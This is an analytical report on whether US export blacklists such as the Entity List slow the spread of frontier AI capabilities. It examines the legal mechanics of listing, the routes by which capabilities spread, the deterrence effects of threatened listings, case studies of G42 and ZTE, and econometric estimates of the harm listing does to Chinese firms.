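# Do Public Blacklists Slow the Spread of Frontier AI Capabilities?

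## What are public blacklists, and how do AI capabilities spread?

A public blacklist is a published government list of named companies or people that carries legal restrictions, a warning, or both. The United States keeps several, and it has put Chinese AI developers, chip designers and chip buyers on them. The usual stated aim is to keep American technology away from a rival's military. A wider hope is that the lists will slow the diffusion of frontier AI, meaning the spread of the most advanced models' capabilities to developers and users who did not first create them. It is unclear whether they do. A listed company may fall behind, or it may find other suppliers, come back under another name, or even gain standing at home. The question has become more pressing because Washington has started to rely on rules that contain no company names, as it did in November 2026 when it restricted Chinese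 companies' use of rented American chips. If such rules account for most of any slowdown, it is uncertain how much the lists still add.

### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The most important blacklist for AI is the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports of US-controlled items need a licence. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces most export rules for civilian goods, runs the list. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), the list began in February 1997 to tell exporters which foreign buyers might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS can list a company that has broken no export rule and whose offending activity involves no American product, so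 it can list an AI developer solely for the research it does and the uses it serves.

BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, an annex to the export regulations, gives an End-User Review Committee the power to decide who goes on the list and who comes off. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any of these agencies can nominate a company by sending the chair a proposal. The committee must vote within 30 days of the proposal's circulation, unless every member agrees to wait. Adding a name takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing the terms of an entry takes a unanimous vote. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to two higher interagency bodies in turn, and then to the President.

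The voting rules make it easier to add a company to the list than to remove one. A single agency's objection can keep a company on the list, at least until another agency escalates the decision. The legal standard for adding a company, "reasonable cause to believe", is fairly low. BIS publishes each addition as a final rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and is not legally required to seek public comment first. A listed company can petition for removal in writing, with supporting documents, but it stays on the list while the committee considers the request and cannot appeal the decision within the export-control system. BIS may remove an entity that has stopped the activity behind its listing and seems unlikely to resume it.

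Publication is also optional. The committee can have an official write privately to an individual exporter, saying that exports to a particular customer now need a licence. These "is informed" letters impose the same kind of duty on their recipients without a public announcement, so a public listing is partly a decision to be seen naming the customer.

### What the licence requirement covers

A listing changes the treatment of "items subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations). Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the regulations' scope, these include every item physically in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, unless a specific exclusion applies. They also include foreign-made goods whose controlled American content exceeds a threshold, usually 25% of the product's value for most destinations, including China. Certain foreign-made "direct products"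 of American technology are covered too, such as a chip from a factory whose essential equipment derives from specified US technology. For some listed companies, a footnote in the entry extends this direct-product rule, so that a foreign manufacturer needs a US licence to supply them with goods it could otherwise sell freely.

The Entity List can restrict exports of items that are not sensitive. An ordinary laptop in an Ohio warehouse is subject to the EAR, but an exporter can send it to most foreign customers without a licence. If the customer is on the Entity List, the exporter may need one. Each entry sets out its own licence requirement. Some entries cover only certain goods, but many cover everything subject to the EAR, including the entry for the Chinese AI developer Zhipu (Federal Register, 2025). Each entry also states how officials will review applications. The most common policy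 is a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse a licence unless the applicant can show a good reason to grant it. The exceptions that let exporters skip a licence in other cases are mostly unavailable for listed customers.

The requirement applies when a listed party is the purchaser, intermediary, recipient or end user in a sale. It covers a listed company's branches, but traditionally did not automatically cover its separately incorporated subsidiaries. A September 2025 rule extended the restrictions to companies that listed ones own 50% or more, but BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that rule until November 9, 2026. A company that acts as a front for a listed one probably still breaks the law.

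Many dealings with a listed company stay legal. American companies can buy from it because BIS has no authority over imports, and a bank can wire it money if the payment has no link to an unlawful export. But BIS tells exporters to treat any dealings with listed parties as a "red flag", its term for a warning sign that calls for extra checks.

### Other lists and what they forbid

Governments publish other lists on similar grounds, and news coverage often calls all of them blacklists. Their legal effects have little in common.

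| List | Publisher | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | US Commerce Department | Supplying the listed party with US-controlled items without a licence |
| Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" | US Defense Department | Defense Department contracts with the company and, from June 2027, indirect purchases of its products |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List | US Treasury | Almost all dealings by Americans, who must also freeze any of the party's assets they hold |
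| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | US Treasury | Buying or selling the company's publicly traded securities, for Americans |
| Advisory that names companies | Various agencies | Nothing |
| Unreliable entity list | China's commerce ministry | Depends on the entry; it can bar a foreign company from trade with China and from investing there |

The Section 1260H list is named after a provision of the defence authorisation act for 2021. It does not restrict exports, so an American firm can still sell a listed company anything it could have sold before. The Treasury's investment list bars Americans from buying a company's shares, but it does not restrict sales of chips or other exports to the company either. A company can be on several lists at once. SenseTime, a Chinese company known for facial recognition, was added to the Entity List in October 2019 and to the Treasury's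 investment list in December 2021.

The SDN List is by far the harshest of these. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a law-journal note, contrasts the Treasury's sanctions, which focus on the parties to a transaction, with the Commerce Department's controls, which focus on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Entity List falls between the two because it names parties but restricts only the goods, software and technology they receive. The SDN List also covers services, so it would stop an American company from renting computers to a listed developer or selling it access to a chatbot, whereas the Entity List generally would not.

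An advisory is at the other extreme because it doesn't require anyone to act. Security agencies may accuse a company by name and in detail, but any effect depends on what readers decide to do with the information.

### Five routes by which capability spreads

A blacklist can directly slow the spread of AI capabilities only if it covers what is spreading. Frontier capabilities spread by at least five routes, and the export regulations treat these routes very differently.

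An Entity listing is better suited to chips than to the other routes by which AI capabilities spread. Developers train and run large models on thousands of specialised processors, mostly of American design, and these are physical goods subject to the EAR. But a separate rule already restricts exports of advanced chips, whether or not the buyer is on a list. BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters need a licence to send these chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, even when the buyer itself is in another country. That requirement dates from November 2023.

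For chips, a listing therefore adds less than it first appears to. It extends the licence requirement to lesser chips, servers, software and ordinary parts, and may also make a refusal more likely. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China to case-by-case review. On the face of the rules, unlisted Chinese buyers of those chips now get that review, while a listed buyer still faces the presumption of denial in its own entry. If so, the relaxation increased the disadvantage of being listed.

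A developer can use chips it does not own by renting computing power in someone else's data centre over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces BIS's position on this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. The agency reaffirmed this in 2014. Export law controls items, whereas a cloud customer receives a service and the chips stay where they are. For years, a listed company that could not buy a chip could in principle rent time on the same chip in a third country. The November 2026 rule limits this access without using the Entity List.

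The third route is distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In its simplest form, a developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's skill. The developer needs one or more accounts to query the stronger model, but doesn't need access to its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that are set during training and determine what a model does.

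An Entity listing seems to do very little to restrict distillation. BIS has long held, as the same Wiley alert explains, that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided that they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The model's answers are information, and Part 734 excludes information that is not "technology" as the regulations define it, which is roughly the know-how needed to develop, make or use an item. An essay or a solved algebra problem would not normally qualify as technology, but instructions for making a controlled component might. Program code is a harder case, because software is itself an item and sending it abroad is an export. Part 734 does not specifically address code that a model writes on request, so a cautious lawyer might well advise against supplying it to a listed customer.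 The more practical obstacles to distillation are the model companies' terms of service and technical defences, which do not depend on whether a customer is listed.

The rules are clearer for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Part 734 treats unclassified technology and software as "published", and therefore outside the regulations, once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is one way to do this. A blacklisted company can therefore download such a model as freely as anyone else. However, some developers release weights under licences that limit redistribution, and those models may not meet the definition.

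The US government briefly tried to control model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for the weights of certain advanced models, but only closed-weight ones, whose developers do not publish the parameters. Cremean found that American controls up to late 2025 concentrated on hardware, and that the few addressing AI software targeted only narrow classes of closed-weight system. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 it deleted the category for model weights. Weights do not usually spread through private transfers, but a company that gave its unpublished weights to a listed developer would probably still need a licence, because a typical entry covers everything subject to the EAR.

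Capabilities also spread outward from listed companies. The Entity List aims to restrict what these companies acquire and does not directly restrict what they release. It does not stop a listed developer from publishing its own model, or an American from downloading it.

The last route is published research and the people who produce it. The exemption for published material covers papers, conference talks and manuscripts intended for journals. A related exemption covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share and whose authors have accepted no restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. An American company can run a joint project with a university on the Entity List if the work stays within this definition. However, input data may still be subject to the EAR, and so may any result the partners decide to keep secret.

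A listing only partly covers people. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Current employees of a listed organisation fall under the same licensing terms as their employer, but former employees do not, and an American firm may hire them after some extra checks. A university's listing does not cover its students either, because BIS does not regard them as an integral part of the institution. A listing does not itself forbid an engineer from leaving an American laboratory for the listed company, but it would forbid handing over unpublished code or technical documents without a licence. The engineer's knowledge of which experiments are worth running is much harder to police, particularly where the underlying ideas are already in print.

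Of the five routes, an Entity listing directly covers one, the chip route, where a broader control already applies. It also covers unpublished code and documents but mostly doesn't cover the rest.

### Lists and country-wide controls

A blacklist applies only to the parties it names. Exporters check each customer against the list before a sale, and a customer with a different name, a different address and no visible connection to a listed party will pass. To add a company, government officials have to identify it, gather evidence and win a vote. A country-wide control covers every company that shares a characteristic, typically the location of its headquarters, so it applies to a new firm without anyone having to nominate it.

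The November 2026 rule on remote access shows the difference. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, since November 19, 2026, an exporter has needed a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes mainland China and Hong Kong.

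"Significant" means above 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the 2023 generation, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. The rule counts linked sites together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them. The rule also applies if a data centre that served other customers later switches to Chinese ones. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

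The rule still regulates the movement of chips. BIS has attached a condition to the hardware that runs computing services, rather than declaring the services themselves to be exports, so chips that never leave the United States appear to fall outside the rule. The rule also leaves the legal status of earlier data-centre deals with Chinese customers uncertain. BIS made claims about that status when it issued the rule, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

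In the same package, BIS added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. It excluded qualifying buyers with American headquarters. Most customers in those countries have presumably done nothing wrong. The usual objection to country-wide controls is that they burden many firms that nobody has accused of anything, and an individual firm has no entry of its own to contest. A blacklist is more selective, and at least in principle a listed firm is given a reason and a way to get off the list.

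The new rule treats Chinese developers that rent chips abroad the same whether or not they are on the Entity List. The basic licence requirement for buying advanced chips has also applied equally to listed and unlisted Chinese companies since 2023. This makes the effect of a listing harder to measure. If a Chinese AI company loses access to the best chips soon after BIS lists it, the listing may have had little to do with the loss, since its unlisted competitors face many of the same restrictions. Measuring the listing's effect requires comparing the company with those competitors and accounting for the country-wide rules in force at the time.

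## Does the threat of a listing change what companies do?

Comparing listed companies with their unlisted competitors can show how much a listing harms the companies that BIS names. But it could miss much of a blacklist's effect, because some unlisted companies may have changed their conduct to stay off the list.

### Denial, deterrence and warning

A listing could slow the spread of AI capabilities through denial, deterrence or warning. Denial means that the listed company loses inputs, such as chips, software and spare parts, and progresses more slowly regardless of how it feels about the listing. Deterrence means that a company stops some conduct, or never starts it, to avoid being listed. Officials may have threatened it directly, or it may have seen what happened to a competitor. Warning means that third parties, such as banks, investors and foreign governments, treat the listed company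 differently even where the law doesn't require them to.

Denial and deterrence partly conflict, because a government has to list a company to deny it anything but can't then threaten it with the same listing. If the government holds back the listing to preserve the threat, the company keeps access to its inputs in the meantime. Officials might therefore prefer a threat when they want a trader to stop reselling chips, but probably want the listing itself when they are trying to slow down a military supplier.

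### How much delay could denial cause?

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much a listing could delay a developer. Suppose that chips account for half of the developer's yearly progress, and that everything else, including training methods, data and staff, accounts for the other half. If a listing cuts the chip half by 20%, total progress falls by 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Twelve months' progress then takes 12 ÷ 0.9, or about 13.3 months. If the cut persists, three years' progress takes 40 months.

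This assumes that the inputs simply add up, so that losing chips has no effect on what the other inputs contribute. That probably isn't quite right. Researchers need chips to test new training methods, so a shortage may slow the other half too. The result depends on how the inputs combine:

| How chips and other inputs combine | Yearly progress after a 20% cut in chips | Time for twelve months' progress |
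|---|---|---|
| They add up, half each | 90% | 13.3 months |
| They multiply, with equal weight | 89% | 13.4 months |
| Developers need them in fixed proportions | 80% | 15 months |

Twelve months' progress could also take less than 13.3 months. A developer short of chips has more reason to work on efficient methods, and any gains would offset part of the loss.

The more serious difficulty is deciding how much of the 20% to attribute to the listing. Suppose country-wide controls would have cut the chip half by 15% anyway. An unlisted Chinese competitor would then need 13.0 months for twelve months' progress, and the listed developer would need 13.3, so the listing itself would delay the developer by about eleven days a year.

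### When should a threat work?

A company deciding whether to continue some conduct, such as reselling servers to a listed customer, has a financial reason to stop if:

chance of a listing × cost of a listing > gain from the conduct

The threat of a listing deters conduct only to the extent that the conduct makes a listing more likely. If BIS would list the company anyway because of its owners or customers, stopping won't keep it off the list. Companies also have less to fear from the same conduct when Washington holds back listings for diplomatic reasons, as it did in 2026.

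Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a listing would cost a company $100 million, and that the conduct earns it $15 million but raises the chance of a listing by 30 percentage points. The expected cost of the conduct is $30 million, so the company should stop. Once BIS has listed the company, it is already bearing the cost, and stopping gives it at most a chance of removal. If that chance is only 5%, stopping is worth an expected $5 million but still costs $15 million, so a company that only cares about money would carry on.

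Removal from the Entity List takes a unanimous vote, so the chance of getting off it seems low for many companies. Even a company with good lawyers can wait a long time. The Wire China describes a Singaporean company that was still "in limbo" when its lawyer appealed to senior Commerce Department officials at the start of Donald Trump's first presidency.

The government can restore some of the threat by keeping harsher measures in reserve. In June 2022, BIS said publicly that two parties in China, both on the Entity List since 2018, were supporting Russia's military despite new export controls. Their existing listings had evidently not dissuaded them. That December, according to BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), the agency extended the restrictions on them to foreign-made goods and made even food and medicine subject to case-by-case review.

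Listing one company may also deter others, but only if they can tell what conduct led to the listing and can give it up without serious harm to their business. The same December 2022 announcement makes this look difficult for Chinese AI companies. BIS added 21 organisations involved in developing, making or selling AI chips, on the grounds that they were, or had close ties to, government organisations supporting China's military and defence industry. A Chinese chip designer that avoided such ties might lose important customers at home, and it would have no assurance that BIS wouldn't list it anyway.

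### What have studies of sanctions found?

Researchers have studied sanctions against countries and armed groups far more than threats to list companies. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, studied United Nations sanctions imposed between 1991 and 2014. It divided them into 56 episodes, because the purpose of sanctions on a country can change over time. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* sets out the group's three categories of purpose: to coerce a target into changing its behaviour, to constrain it by limiting its access to critical goods or funds, or to signal disapproval and stigmatise it.

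Biersteker and Bergeijk report that sanctions were effective about 27% of the time at constraining or signalling, but only 10% of the time at coercing. Constraining is close to denial, and signalling is related to warning. Coercion is the nearest match to persuading a listed company to reform, which is harder than deterring an unlisted one.

These rates are a rough guide at best. With 56 episodes, a 10% success rate means about half a dozen successes at most, and researchers had to judge whether sanctions caused each one. Coercion might work better on companies than on these targets, since a company can drop a customer much more easily than an armed group can give up a war. But UN sanctions bind all member states, whereas a company on an American list may be able to buy from a country that doesn't enforce it.

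Older research was similarly discouraging. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled a well-known dataset of 115 sanctions episodes and coded about a third as successes (Nooruddin 2011). The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the cases in 1997 and accepted only five as successes, partly because he thought military force had decided many of the others.

But all of these figures describe sanctions that governments imposed. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that this makes sanctions look less effective than they are. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they are imposed. Most successes should therefore come at the threat stage, and the targets that are sanctioned should mostly be the stubborn ones. This is a selection effect, in which the way cases enter a sample distorts the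 results. Suppose a government threatens 100 companies, 60 comply, and it lists the other 40, of which four later reform. The listings have a success rate of 10%, but the threats and listings together changed the conduct of 64 companies.

Later researchers collected data on threats as well as imposed sanctions, and found that threats often work. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American foreign aid, cites evidence that threats of severe costs are far more effective than other threats. It also argues that an existing aid relationship makes threats stronger. By analogy, a company that depends heavily on American suppliers should be easier to influence than one that has already replaced them.

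The selection effect is a reason to doubt that a poor record among listed companies means the list has failed. But it doesn't show that the list has succeeded, because companies that quietly changed their behavior are hard to count. The effect also arises only if companies have a chance to concede to a demand before they are listed, and BIS often lists Chinese companies without publicly asking them for anything first.

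The US government has done little to answer this question. In a 2019 review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies had studied the effects of sanctions on particular targets but had not assessed whether sanctions achieved broader policy goals. Officials said it was hard to separate the effects of sanctions from those of other events.

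In September 2025, GAO reported on the sanctions and export controls that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Agencies believed the export controls had hindered Russia's efforts to obtain American military technology without completely preventing them. But GAO found that the agencies could not fully assess their progress because they had no clearly defined objectives linked to measurable outcomes and targets, and it recommended that they set some. These controls were among the most closely watched in decades, so the government probably doesn't have better measurements of how the threat of an AI-related listing affects companies.

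### Did the threat of a listing open China to inspections?

The BIS policy on end-use checks provides an unusually close approximation to a test, because BIS announced a threat, set a deadline and offered companies a way to avoid the penalty. In these checks, American officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that it is genuine and that exported goods are where they should be. When BIS cannot complete a check, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which has milder consequences than an Entity listing. Exporters can no longer use licence exceptions for sales to that buyer and, where no licence is needed, must get a signed statement from the buyer before shipping.

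On October 7, 2022, Matthew Axelrod, then the Commerce Department's top export enforcement official, issued a policy with two deadlines. If a foreign government failed to enable a check on a company within 60 days of a request, BIS could put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a completed check, BIS would start moving it to the Entity List. On the same day, BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List and removed nine, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022).

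China began allowing checks soon after the policy took effect. The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022) records that BIS removed 26 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List on December 16, after verifying them. BIS removed another 27 in August 2023, according to its *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023). That December, Axelrod (2023) told Congress that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before the policy, and that BIS had completed over 130 in the year after it. He said that the policy "led directly" to the improvement.

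Axelrod was describing the success of his own policy, and there are other possible explanations. China was under strict Covid restrictions for most of the two years without checks. The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) reports that cooperation improved once the lockdowns ended. Diplomacy may also have helped. The August 2023 removals came shortly before US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo visited China. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that a new bilateral group on export enforcement held its first meeting during her visit.

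The timing of the December 2022 removals supports Axelrod's account. China lifted most of its Covid restrictions only on December 7, so BIS probably completed many of the checks while the restrictions were still in place. If the second 60-day period for companies already on the Unverified List started on October 7, it expired on December 6, just over a week before BIS announced the removals. The nine removals in October are harder to explain, because BIS attributed them to successful checks. Either those checks were more than two years old or some cooperation had resumed before the policy.

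BIS applied the same policy to Russia, but the Russian government continued to prevent checks, and in December 2022 BIS moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List. The deterrence condition would predict this difference. The United States had already imposed sweeping export controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so an Entity listing threatened fairly little additional harm. Chinese companies on the Unverified List could still buy many American goods, so they had more to lose.

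The threat probably changed behaviour in China, though reopening and diplomacy may account for much of the later increase in checks. Cooperation was incomplete. Kurland (2024), another BIS enforcement official, testified that the agency added 31 parties in China to the Unverified List during 2023 because it could not schedule timely checks.

The concession was fairly small. The Chinese government, which controls access to the companies, had to allow visits, and most of the companies had little to lose from them. According to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach* (2024), a summary of a congressional committee's findings, checks in China need Beijing's approval and must take place within 180 days of shipment. Elsewhere, American officers can often check goods for up to five years. A buyer could pass an inspection and divert the goods later. Inspectors also can't tell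 who is renting the chips in a data centre by counting them.

Passing a check didn't guarantee that a company would stay off the Entity List either. One of the 26 Chinese organisations removed from the Unverified List in December 2022 was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes chipmaking machinery. BIS added it to the Entity List at the same time, for reasons unrelated to the checks, and so reported a net figure of 25 removals. If companies expect to be listed whatever they do, they have less reason to cooperate.

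### Why did G42 break with its Chinese suppliers?

The most relevant case for AI is G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42 had used servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology company on the Entity List, and owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In December 2023, G42 said it would phase out Chinese hardware. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (Confino, 2023). Two months later, Xiao said G42 had divested all its earlier investments in China (Bloomberg, *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence*, 2024).

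The threat of a listing seems to have been real. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reports that the Biden administration had considered adding G42 to the Entity List. American intelligence agencies had reportedly concluded in 2022 that G42 technology passed to Huawei had helped China improve its air-to-air missiles, a claim G42 calls false and defamatory. The best-known public call for a listing came in January 2024, a month after G42 announced the break. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), the committee's chairman asked the Commerce Department to examine G42 for inclusion. The letter can't have caused G42's decision, but it may have encouraged the company to follow through.

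G42 also had a lot to gain. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) describes the divestment as an exchange for assured access to American AI technology, including Nvidia's chips. Xiao also gave a commercial reason, telling the Financial Times that G42's Chinese partners were "not leaders in this domain". A G42 executive said that talks with Microsoft about replacing its technology had begun at the end of 2022, DIGITIMES reported. If that is accurate, G42 was considering the change about a year before it announced the break, though American pressure may also have started by then.

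Washington could also have withheld chips from G42 without a listing, by refusing its suppliers the licences that American rules already required for advanced chip sales to the UAE. A listing would have gone further by restricting ordinary servers and software and alarming G42's partners. But the licence requirement alone gave the US government a great deal of influence over G42, which wanted to build large AI data centres.

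G42's break with China was also less complete than Xiao suggested. In July 2024, Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* reported that Lunate, another of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies, had taken over management of G42's China-focused fund. The fund held stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. G42 had given up the assets, but Sheikh Tahnoon still controlled them. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever separate from China entirely.

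G42's rewards kept growing after that, for reasons that had less and less to do with China. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised exports of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 and a Saudi company. In July 2026, BIS gave two UAE-based AI companies, one of which Il Foglio identifies as G42, access to advanced chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) requires the companies to become American by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their approved status. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) suggests several motives, including Emirati investment, support for the United States in its war with Iran and financial ties to President Trump's family. It found no visible new Emirati concessions on China.

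G42's case is therefore reasonable evidence that American pressure can change the behaviour of a company that needs American technology. It is much weaker evidence that the threat of a listing in particular can do so, since the licence requirement and the promised rewards also gave G42 reasons to change. The bargain probably made it harder for Huawei to sell to G42, but it did so by giving the Gulf more access to frontier hardware. The July 2026 rule leaves BIS's restrictions on particular end users in force, so BIS could still list G42, and exporters would then need a licence again.

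### What did ZTE change?

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, is one of the few large Chinese companies to have come off the Entity List after a settlement. BIS added it in March 2016 for a scheme to supply Iran with American technology, and published internal ZTE documents describing how to evade export rules. Within weeks, BIS issued a temporary licence that largely restored ZTE's supplies, and renewed it repeatedly while the company cooperated. The listing therefore disrupted ZTE's supply of parts very little during the year it lasted, and worked mainly as a threat.

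In March 2017, ZTE agreed to plead guilty and pay about $892 million in penalties, and BIS removed it from the list later that month. The threat to its supplies probably contributed to this outcome, but ZTE was also facing a criminal prosecution, which most listed companies are not. The investigation alone had not been enough to stop ZTE, which resumed shipments to Iran even though American investigators had been looking into its business there since 2012.

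ZTE's reform was only partial. It had told the US government it would discipline the employees involved, but later admitted it had paid many of them full bonuses. In April 2018, BIS responded with a denial order, a separate and harsher measure that bars a company from transactions involving items subject to American export rules. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within weeks it announced it had stopped its main operations. By July it had paid a further $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted outside compliance monitors, and BIS had lifted the order.

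The 2018 events show how much damage denial can do to a company without alternative suppliers. They are weaker evidence about the Entity List, because the denial order did the damage. ZTE's recovery also depended partly on political help that another company could not count on. In May 2018, during trade negotiations between the United States and China, Trump announced that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business.

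ZTE could also comply without giving up much. Prosecutors valued the American goods it had shipped to Iran at about $32 million, a tiny amount compared with its business that relied on American parts. A Chinese AI developer might have to stop working with its own government or military to satisfy Washington. It would gain much more by continuing, and Beijing might not let it stop.

### The threat to data-centre operators

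BIS's current threats over AI are aimed partly at companies more like G42. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its November rule on rented computing power, BIS says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider Entity listings for the foreign companies and people involved. This puts data-centre operators and chip traders in third countries at risk, along with any Chinese customers they serve.

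An operator in Malaysia, for example, would have good reason to take the threat of a listing seriously. Its whole business probably depends on American chips, while Chinese developers may be only some of its customers. It also knows which conduct to avoid. It would take the risk mainly if it believed BIS wouldn't find out, particularly if the customer rents through an intermediary. It is too early to know how many operators have turned such customers away. If they do, it will be hard to tell whether they feared a listing or the loss of their next chip licence.

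## What happens to companies after they are listed?

A data-centre operator's fear of a listing is reasonable only if listings do serious harm. Economists have measured that harm mainly by studying Chinese companies on the Entity List, and most of their papers date from 2024 or later. The evidence that listed companies lose American suppliers is fairly strong. How much the companies shrink is less clear, and economists disagree about whether they do more or less research after being listed.

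### Comparing listed and unlisted companies

Nearly all of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in a similar untreated group over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average listed company's revenue fell from 200 million yuan before its listing to 180 million afterwards, while revenue at similar unlisted companies grew by 10%, from 100 million to 110 million. If the listed companies would have grown at the same rate without the listing, they would have reached 220 million yuan. The estimated effect of the listing is therefore a loss of 40 million yuan, or 18%.

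The method accounts for anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession or a country-wide control on chips. But it assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the listing. BIS doesn't pick companies at random, and it may well choose those that are growing fastest or have the closest ties to the state. Researchers can check whether the groups grew at similar rates before the listing, but they can't observe how the listed companies would have grown without it.

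The method also assumes that a listing does not affect unlisted companies, which is probably false. An unlisted competitor may win the listed company's customers, which would make the comparison overstate the harm. American suppliers may also become wary of Chinese customers in general, which would hurt unlisted companies too and make the comparison understate the harm.

### How much do listed companies shrink?

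*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to measure how a listing affects a company's finances. The three researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They searched Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts, for 1,227 Chinese companies on the Entity List. Orbis had some financial data on 660 of them, but only 149 had enough years of accounts, including at least three after the listing. The data run from 2012 to 2024.

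The comparison group came from the 57 industries in which BIS had listed at least one company. For each year, Albertson and colleagues compared the newly listed companies only with companies that BIS had not yet listed, because companies already hurt by a listing would not show normal growth. They gave more weight to unlisted companies that had resembled the listed ones before the listing. The average listed company in the sample had revenue of about 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) and about 640 employees before its listing, so the results apply better to medium-sized businesses than to giants such as Huawei.

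Companies did much worse than the comparison group in the five years after they were listed. The middle column below shows the average falls that Albertson and colleagues report.

| Outcome | Reported fall | Fall if the reported figure is a log coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Intangible assets, such as patents and licences | 61% | 46% |
| Revenue | 58% | 44% |
| Cash | 51% | 40% |
| Cost of goods sold | 44% | 36% |
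| Current liabilities | 42% | 34% |
| Total assets | 36% | 30% |
| Employees | 33% | 28% |

The reported percentages probably overstate the losses. Economists often run these comparisons on the logarithms of revenue and other outcomes, which produces a coefficient rather than a percentage. The two are nearly the same for small effects (a coefficient of −0.05 means a fall of 4.9%) but differ for large ones. A coefficient of −0.58 means a fall of only 44%, because e^−0.58 is 0.56. Albertson and colleagues used logarithms and describe no conversion, so their 58% is most likely a coefficient of −0.58. If they converted the figures without mentioning it, the middle column is correct.

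The figures measure how far listed companies fell behind the path they would otherwise have followed, not how far they shrank from their earlier size. If comparable companies grew by 50% over the period, a listed company 44% below that path would still have 84% of the revenue it started with.

The gap widened with time. The reported fall in revenue was 35% after one year and 82% after five, and the fall in employment grew from 17% to 64%. If these figures are log coefficients, they correspond to falls of 30% and 56% in revenue, and of 16% and 47% in employment. The five-year figures are less reliable than the averages because they cover only companies that BIS listed before 2020. BIS had listed relatively few Chinese companies by then, and those companies had less warning than later ones, so they probably had less time to stockpile parts or find other suppliers. The effect may therefore appear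 to grow partly because the one-year and five-year figures cover different sets of companies.

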